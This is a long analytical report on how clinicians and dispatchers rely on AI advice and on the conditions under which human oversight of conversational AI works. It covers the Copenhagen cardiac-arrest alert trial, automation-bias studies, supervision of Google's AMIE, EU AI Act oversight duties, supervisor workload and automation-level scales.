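| | Cardiac arrest | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

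Only 944 of the 5,310 alerts, or 17.8%, were true. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, the share of true alerts is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, most alerts are false unless *c* is extremely close to 1.

When dispatchers concluded that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the software. Most of this gap comes from the software's lower specificity. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of calls without a cardiac arrest, while dispatchers wrongly flagged 0.4%, a difference of about 3,700 false alarms over nearly 168,000 calls.

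### Whether the dispatchers were wrong to ignore alerts

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have provided more education first. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, but they would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is an increase of 2.7%, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

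When the dispatchers and the software disagreed, the dispatchers were usually right. The trial produced 4,283 false alerts, visible or hidden, and in 2,764 of those calls the dispatcher sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway. Dispatcher and software therefore disagreed on the remaining 1,519 false alerts and on the 54 arrests that only the software recognised. The software was right in those 54 cases, about 3.4% of the disagreements.

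The dispatchers' scepticism looks sensible for deciding whether to send a doctor. But a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest easily justifies taking a few seconds to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally. The trial's instructions covered only ignoring the alert or sending everything. Asking one more question might have caught some of the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite a visible alert.

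### Limits of the trial, and later studies

The trial was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help, so even if they had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the number of calls expecting a 10-point difference. They would have needed about 1,700 arrests in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the 2.6-point gain they observed. A standard calculation puts the true effect between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 6.8, so the alerts could be useless or could prevent most of the remaining misses.

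The same dispatchers worked with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls without alerts, which would make the difference look smaller. The software didn't process a quarter of all calls because its servers were too small. These outages were spread evenly and shouldn't have biased the comparison, but they meant that when no alert appeared, a dispatcher couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing, had hidden its alert or wasn't running.

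Later studies have mostly tested software on past calls. ILCOR describes a Swedish system that recognised 86% of 851 arrests, against 84% for dispatchers. It had a clearer lead in the first minute, when it recognised 36% and they recognised 25%. The software found 52 arrests that the dispatchers missed, and missed 38 that they found. Another study looked at the arrests that a machine learning model missed. The caller described a different condition in 31% of them and said the patient was breathing normally in 28%. Both would mislead a dispatcher as well, so software and dispatchers may often fail on the same calls.

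In *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, Li, Shi and colleagues used call-takers' notes from Nanning, China, to predict which patients would die or deteriorate before reaching hospital. The 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 32.1% of these outcomes in 2025. Nobody has yet shown the predictions to dispatchers during calls. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, found only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and activating the emergency response. The Copenhagen trial is the only randomised study in ILCOR's table, so how dispatchers respond to better alerts has hardly been studied.

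### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Experiments with doctors have mostly found the opposite problem, over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the drop but still left it large.

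People may defer to advice in general, not only to advice from machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), human experimenters wrote all the advice but attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was attributed to an AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free recommendations. After statistical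 adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the three altered cases was about twice as large.

Correct advice probably raised the second group's score above what those doctors would have managed alone, so part of that gap may come from help that the first group didn't get. Because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, it shows that wrong advice leads to worse results than correct advice, but not that it leads to worse results than no advice.

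A person who agrees with a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily over-relying on it, because they might have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because hard cases mislead people and software in similar ways. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = .09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated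 with the assistant's maker.

Researchers can't separate reliance from shared mistakes unless they know what people thought before seeing the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin disease. The doctors then saw an LLM's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

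When a doctor was wrong and the LLM was right, the doctor switched to the LLM's answer in 64.3% of cases. When the doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 64.6%. Both figures would be 100% if reliance were perfect, so these doctors sometimes relied on the LLM too little and sometimes too much. Doctors who thought that no source passage supported the LLM's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought that one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

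Those are small numbers, and the researchers didn't vary the passages at random, so a doctor who already found the LLM's answer plausible may also have been more generous in judging its sources. Still, a busy doctor could easily be misled by a source that deals with the right disease but doesn't prove the answer.

Nurses may be at least as vulnerable to wrong AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The format of advice also matters. In an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the LLM listed five possibilities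 than when it gave one.

### Reliance in working clinics

In ordinary work, under-reliance may be the larger problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half worked with an LLM that checked their notes and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

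Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Low reliance may be one reason good advice had so little effect, though most of these patients would have recovered anyway. The experts also judged from the records, without patients waiting to be seen.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial in real care, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, so the doctors probably did not copy it wholesale. But the researchers did not insert errors into the assessments, so the trial can't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong one.

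Experiments and clinics probably differ partly because advice is easier to follow in an experiment. Following it in a written case takes a click, whereas in a clinic it can mean another test, a longer visit or a bill that the patient can't pay. The advice in experiments also contains many more errors than a decent product's would, and participants have no time to learn how far to trust the system. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, earlier experiments had mixed results on whether time pressure strengthens automation bias, and the effect may depend on the task. Findings about radiologists may therefore not apply to dispatchers.

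### Fluent and confident wording

Members of the public have less knowledge to check an answer against, so good prose might sway them more easily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that fluent explanations make LLMs' advice more credible. But *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it only plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, because none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

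The closest evidence on lay users comes from an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. People agreed with an LLM less often when its answers included openly doubtful wording, but the experiment didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. That result is about stated trust, which is weaker evidence than a changed decision.

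Confident wording may not suit everyone. Lee and See cite research in which "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. Lay users also don't believe everything a chatbot tells them, as the Oxford trial showed when participants left correct suggestions unused.

### Remedies

Training, the usual first suggestion, was not enough to stop wrong advice from lowering doctors' scores in the Pakistani trial. The doctors had completed 20 hours on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped at all. Training people in the task itself has a better record. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites work by Hardeland and colleagues in which teaching, simulations and feedback raised dispatchers'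 recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95%, and late recognition fell from 21% to 6%. Such training leaves fewer arrests for an alert to catch, but it doesn't correct misplaced reliance.

A higher alert threshold produces fewer false alarms, which are a common cause of under-reliance. For half of Copenhagen's alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the software's specificity would have to rise from 97.4% to about 99.4%. Raising the threshold also lowers sensitivity, so the developers would need a better model to achieve this. Hiding alerts when the dispatcher already suspects an arrest would give dispatchers even more reason to ignore the remaining alerts, since only about 3% of those would be true by the trial's figures. No trial in ILCOR's table compares thresholds on live calls, so the case for changing them is based on calculations.

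*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. Deciding first makes them think the case through and lets them notice when they disagree with the machine. But all the doctors in Chanda's study answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the LLM was wrong. The method suits a doctor reading an X-ray better than a dispatcher, for whom waiting could use up the alert's 20-second lead. A dispatch centre could try a smaller version, in which the dispatcher records whether the patient is breathing normally and the software immediately alerts them if its estimate conflicts with the answer.

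Among ways to reduce over-reliance on LLMs, showing users confidence levels has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a confidence score with a green, amber or red light. The score was the average of ratings that three LLMs from different families gave the recommendation. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

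The trial can't show which of the two signals worked. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors and the three rating models were unlikely to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer. A doctor who had learned to trust the light might be worse off than one who had never seen it. The natural next test would use mistakes the LLM made itself, and measure separately how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they follow right advice.

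## Human oversight and the conditions under which it works

Human oversight means any arrangement by which a person can notice, stop or correct what a system does before harm results. It covers doctors who read an LLM's suggestion but still make the diagnosis themselves. It also covers dialogue systems that talk to patients and callers on their own, where a person's only role may be to watch for mistakes.

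### Four forms of oversight

In live monitoring, a person follows the conversation as it happens and can intervene. With approval, the system prepares a reply or a plan, which a person must release before it reaches the user. With escalation, the system works alone until the user asks for a person or an alarm alerts one. In review afterwards, a person reads the transcript or listens to the recording.

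*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several medical services that pair chatbots with clinicians. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor has 15 minutes to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo, and can edit replies or take over. K Health's chatbot interviews patients and suggests treatments, but a doctor must review the case before a patient gets a prescription. In India, ASHABot answers questions from community health workers, and when it can't, nurse-midwives vote on an answer.

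The later a person intervenes, the fewer harms they can prevent. A patient might follow one of Mo's replies before the doctor has rated it. Escalation gives no protection against mistakes that neither the system nor the user notices. Later review helps the person in the conversation only if the harm is slow. A reviewer can reverse a wrongly refused refund the next morning, but if a caller's husband had stopped breathing, the review can only protect later callers.

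### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor, the person who carries out the oversight, needs information, time, competence, authority and a manageable workload. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what a high-risk system must enable supervisors to do, and Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses the system. The table compares these five conditions with the current text of both articles, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14* and its edition of Article 26.

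| Condition | How it can be missing | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The transcript has lost the word "won't" | Supervisors can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output (Article 14) |
| Time | An alert arrives 20 seconds before two aircraft meet | No specific time, but measures must be "commensurate with the risks" (Article 14) |
| Competence | Somebody without medical training approves a dose | Competence and training (Article 26), and awareness of automation bias (Article 14) |
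| Authority | An agent sees the fraud but can't stop the payment | Power to override an output or stop the system (Article 14), and authority (Article 26) |
| Manageable workload | One person watches too many conversations | Nothing specific, beyond "necessary support" (Article 26) |

The Act is weakest on time and workload. Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, leaves organisations free to decide how to use their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A provider's instructions could allow one supervisor to watch at most five conversations, and its customers would have to comply. But the two articles don't require the provider to set a limit, and doing so would make its product look more expensive than its competitors'. The Act does set a number in one case, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in a crowd), where two qualified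 people must normally confirm a match separately before an organisation acts on it.

Article 14 also calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A dialogue system that simply stops leaves the caller in silence, so on an emergency line a safe state would have to mean that a dispatcher has picked up the call.

The provision on automation bias requires only that providers enable supervisors to "remain aware" of this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

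### A doctor watching every chat

One study in Boston met most of these conditions by assigning a dedicated doctor to each conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's AI system for medical interviews, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. Google's parent company funded the study and employs many of its authors.

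Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The system asked about symptoms and medical history, then named possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. The clinician due to see the patient received a transcript and a summary.

Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns as supervisor. The supervisor followed the chat through screen sharing on a video call, with their own camera and microphone off, and had instructions to stop it if any of four things happened:

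- there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or somebody else;
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end the session.

Straight after the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient to address concerns and correct any mistakes AMIE had made. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused to check that the supervision was working and saw no need to change it.

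One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE, and the supervisors stopped none of the chats. Three times, a supervisor added something during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

By the 3/*n* rule, a record of no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. That limit assumes all 100 chats used the same system, but the researchers switched to a smaller, faster model halfway through because replies had become slow. Each model was therefore used in only about 50 chats, and its true stop rate could be as high as 6%.

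The count also depends on how well the supervisors spotted danger. The study didn't test this, though it could have done so by planting harmful replies in practice chats. If the supervisors noticed only half of the dangerous chats, the limits would double. Other doctors later rated the transcripts and found few faults, mostly gaps in the medical or family history, so it is less likely that the supervisors missed much. But the patients knew a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's answers less safe.

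Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, children, and patients whose main language wasn't English. No participant turned out to need emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient.

Screening missed two of the 114 patients who started. They had booked for something else, but during the chat they turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, so the researchers removed them from the study. A booking or non-emergency line will also receive such conversations, but it can't remove them from its results. The other 12 patients who didn't finish dropped out because of system failures, technical problems or departures from the study's procedure.

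The supervision relied on screen sharing, which required a laptop or desktop computer, so patients who had only a phone couldn't take part. More than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits in that period were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or over.

Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It ranked the right one among its first three in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%).

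Tests had confirmed only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses. The other 52 rested on a clinician's judgement, and the clinic had sent AMIE's list to the clinicians who saw these patients. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score its accuracy. It was somewhat more accurate on the 52 unconfirmed cases, but the difference wasn't significant, and those complaints may be easier to diagnose. Some clinicians never saw the list. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

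Doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which, and found them similar in overall quality. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, but the clinicians had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and read the full medical record.

The arrangement used more professional time than an ordinary visit because it required one doctor for each chat and another clinician at the appointment. That is reasonable in a first trial but would not help a clinic that is short of doctors. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no comparison group, so it can't measure any benefit over ordinary care.

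### Advice that waits for a doctor

A doctor can supervise in less time if they don't have to be present during the chat. In 2025, Vedadi and colleagues tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but withholds any diagnosis or recommendation specific to that patient until a doctor approves it.

A second program checks each of AMIE's replies before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, trying up to three times. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. After the chat, a third program writes a note with the symptoms, findings, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can edit the note and the draft, which appear beside the full transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

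For the test, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case ran three times, once with AMIE taking the history, once with a doctor who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another 19 rated the results.

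| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct (graded by an LLM) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseeing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The clinicians probably do better in their normal work. They had no training in holding back advice or in consulting by text, and doctors learn to form a diagnosis as they ask questions. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the figures to compare the professions.

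Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than they would on a full text consultation. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Doctors took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than those of the human groups, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews, the overseeing doctors described the work as a considerable effort.

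The overseeing doctors' edits didn't reliably improve the result. For AMIE's cases, the edits improved the list of diagnoses in four of the 60, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in the other 43. The raters also judged that the doctors had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. This may be partly statistical, because almost any change to an unusually good first draft is likely to make it worse. The doctors also had no training in the task.

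The doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and they often added a test or a more urgent level of care. A supervisor in this design therefore seems more useful for checking facts and urgency than for reconsidering the diagnosis. A service could shorten the review, for example by marking the sentence in the transcript that supports each statement in the note.

Requiring approval before the system can give advice works poorly in emergencies. Under the study's definition, telling a patient to go to hospital now would seem to count as individual advice, which AMIE must withhold. The overseeing doctors also complained that they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. A live service would need an exception that lets the system send people with warning signs to emergency care at once, and the system would have to detect those signs. AMIE asked about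 64.2% of the warning signs on the case writers' lists, more than either group of clinicians did, although a good clinician wouldn't need to ask about all of them.

### One supervisor, twenty conversations

Live supervision is cheaper than having a person hold the conversation only if each supervisor handles several conversations at once. Suppose one supervisor has 20 conversations, and each needs attention once every two hours, for four minutes on average. A request then arrives every six minutes on average, so the supervisor is busy 67% of the time.

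Requests can wait a long time even when the supervisor is free for a third of the day, because they don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), the mean wait is *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the mean handling time and *ρ* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With *s* at four minutes and *ρ* at two thirds, the mean wait is eight minutes, and about 48% of requests wait longer than four minutes.

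| Conversations per supervisor | Share of time busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 48 seconds |
| 10 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 20 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 56 minutes |

If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by ten percentage points a minute, an eight-minute wait means a loss of 80 points, and most patients' chance is lower than that to begin with. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised arrests in under two minutes on average. A supervisor overseeing only five conversations would still add an average of 48 seconds to the time the system took to raise the alarm.

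The formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many are already waiting. If a waiting conversation can't generate a second request, the mean wait falls to about five minutes, which is still far too long.

Sharing conversations among supervisors shortens waits much more. Two supervisors who share 40 conversations are each as busy as before, but the mean wait falls to 3.2 minutes because one is often free when the other isn't. With ten supervisors and 200 conversations, the mean wait is about 13 seconds. A large centre can therefore offer supervision that a small one can't, if any supervisor can take any conversation.

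Supervisors can also take emergencies first. A single supervisor with 20 conversations would reach a rare emergency after an average of two minutes and 40 seconds if they finished their current request first, and almost at once if they dropped it. But this works only if the system correctly identifies the emergency. Sharing works less well when requests come in bursts, as they do after a storm or a large crash.

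Overload is easier to detect with approval than with live monitoring. When doctors fall behind on approvals, a queue builds up and patients complain, but when a supervisor falls behind on monitoring, the unwatched conversations carry on as normal and nobody may notice. However, a supervisor with a long approval queue may start to approve messages without reading them. A service should record the time spent on each message, which would reveal this.

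### Green's objection

A rule that requires human oversight could do harm if the oversight doesn't work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

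Green's argument starts from evidence that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them, partly because they rely too much on the algorithm. If so, requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe without making it safe, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the junior employee who was supposed to catch the error.

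Seattle's fire department gave the kind of answer Green distrusts when it pointed to the dispatcher's authority but had no figures on patients.

Green writes mainly about courts, welfare offices and child protection, and uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the time of a particular decision. The argument therefore applies most directly to approval and to advice for dispatchers, and less to a team that reviews transcripts weekly.

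*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy, robustness and risk management. On paper, then, a provider can no longer make up for an inaccurate system by adding a human supervisor.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't treat a system as low-risk just because it requires a person to be involved. However, the person's role can help show that the exemption for procedural or preparatory work applies. Providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies, so some may use a nominal supervisor to claim it.

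Researchers who study effective oversight argue that people who fail at it under bad conditions can succeed under better ones. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a supervisor needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The last two go beyond the conditions in the AI Act. A supervisor with full authority and good information may still be exhausted, or care more about clearing the queue than finding mistakes.

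Some evidence supports this reply. Doctors did better with ChatGPT's advice when they also saw how reliable it was, and the doctors who oversaw AMIE corrected its invented details. But people can also use the reply to excuse any failure, because after an accident they can always point to a missing condition. The reply is convincing only if an organisation states the conditions in advance and then measures whether supervisors working under them catch errors.

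Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A clinic could test doctors' oversight of a dialogue system in the same way, by adding faulty notes to a doctor's approval queue, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctor catches on a normal shift with a normal workload. If doctors miss half of the planted errors, the safety case should put the miss rate for real errors at about half too. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the clinic should model them on mistakes the system has made.

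Green proposes institutional oversight as a remedy. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human supervision works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Green does not want to abolish human supervisors or ban algorithms.

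For the imagined police line, the authority would have to publish its hazard analysis, its staffing calculation and the results of its tests on supervisors before the system took its first call. The requirement would delay good systems as well as bad ones, and a city council may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Councillors also can't correct a wrong answer during a call, so an approved system would still need supervisors with the time and power to step in.

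## Degrees between assistance and replacement

Most dialogue systems in high-risk settings fall somewhere between assisting people and replacing them. With one system, a doctor reads every message before the patient gets it, while with another, a dispatcher hears only the calls that a phone system passes on. The makers of both could say that their software assists people. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen et al., 2023) reviewed the research and found that assisting decisions was AI's most common role. But that description doesn't show how much of a decision the software has made by the time a person sees it.

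### Four kinds of work

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Designers can automate each part to a different degree. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software, for example, automated the gathering and analysis but left the choice and the action to the dispatcher.

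The three authors give a ten-level scale for the choice itself. At level 1, the person gets no help. The computer offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first, and the person learns less and less about it. At level 10, it ignores the person altogether.

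Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the supervisor is not paying attention. If a supervisor with 20 conversations is busy with one, a level 5 system waits for approval in the others, while a level 6 system goes ahead without it.

Parasuraman and colleagues accept a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, provided the software is reliable. They are more cautious about automating decisions, and favour a low level of automation where a wrong decision is dangerous and conditions keep changing, as in air traffic control. One reason is that people who no longer make the decisions lose track of the situation and eventually lose their skill.

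### The European aviation regulator's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a shorter scale based on the same four kinds of work. The table follows the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is teaming between people and AI, and level 3 is advanced automation.

| Level | What the software does | Authority left to the person |
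|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose | Full |
| 2A | Chooses and acts as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Chooses and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Chooses and acts, and the person steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Chooses and acts without supervision | None |

At level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the division of work is fixed in advance. At level 2B, which it calls collaboration, the person and the software share a goal and can redistribute the work as the situation changes. Conversation matters most at level 2B because each side has to keep the other informed. EASA's guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

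The scale helps regulators decide how much evidence to demand before anyone uses a product. But the authority column describes the design, and a person with full authority on paper may have little influence in practice. Copenhagen's dispatchers and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment all had full authority, but the dispatchers mostly relied on their own judgment, while the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

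### A test for who decides

A better test is whether the person has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and whether they sometimes do change it. The second condition is needed because any organisation can claim that its staff are free to disagree.

A doctor who works out every answer alone and agrees with the software each time is still deciding, but leaves the same record as one who never reads the drafts. Planting errors in the drafts can distinguish them. The test also doesn't measure whether the person decides well. The doctors overseeing AMIE were certainly deciding, but they made the list of diagnoses worse more often than better.

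Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the drafts a clinic's system produces contain a serious fault, and a doctor has approved 500 in a row without a change. About 25 of those drafts were probably faulty. The doctor could have changed them but didn't, so in effect the system's drafts became the final decisions. If the audit had found no faults, the same approval record would be no cause for concern.

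When a phone system chooses which callers reach a person, the dispatcher decides only what happens to the callers who get through. The system decides for everyone else, because the dispatcher doesn't know they called. Suppose the imagined police line receives 100 emergencies a year and the system transfers 90. A report on the transferred calls would show dispatchers making every decision, and it would leave out the ten emergencies that never reached them. The test therefore has to cover every call, including those that no person heard.

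Software that selects what a person gets to know can in effect make the decision for them. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about a tight chest and a cough, but the summary for the clinician mentions only the cough. The clinician has full authority and may rewrite one plan in five, so the clinic's records of human oversight look excellent. But the clinician can't act on the missing symptom without learning about it, which would require reading the transcript or asking the patient again. This software would still be at level 1A, the lowest level on EASA's scale.

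An air traffic controller's software warns of a conflict and proposes only one solution, a left turn for one of the aircraft. The controller can refuse, but then has to find another solution. With five minutes left, that is ordinary work. With 20 seconds left, of which giving the instruction and hearing the readback may take ten, the controller can do little except accept. Whether the controller really makes the decision therefore depends on the time available, even when the screen and the official level of automation are the same.

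### Three kinds of tool for air traffic control

"AI in air traffic control" can mean software that forecasts, answers questions, or talks to pilots, and these uses leave very different amounts of work to people.

Forecasting tools are the oldest kind. Air traffic control centres have used conflict probes for decades. These tools project each aircraft's path about 20 minutes ahead and warn the controller if two aircraft will come too close. They gather and analyse information without any dialogue, and the controller can compare their warnings with the radar picture.

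ChatATC is a conversational assistant built for flow managers, who limit how many aircraft may head for a crowded airport each hour but don't direct individual aircraft. One of their methods is the ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports when, for example, a storm reduces how many landings their destination can handle. Abdulhak, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *ChatATC*, trained an LLM on more than 80,000 records of such programs being issued, revised or cancelled between 2000 and 2023. A manager could then ask in plain language how long a past program lasted, what arrival rate it set or what caused it.

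ChatATC answered many such questions correctly but had trouble with superlatives, such as which program was the longest. This weakness matters because a manager seeking a precedent for an exceptional storm is likely to ask about extremes. Abdulhak and colleagues chose strategic planning because it isn't safety-critical. A wrong answer would be more likely to cause needless delays than a collision, and the manager has time to check the original record.

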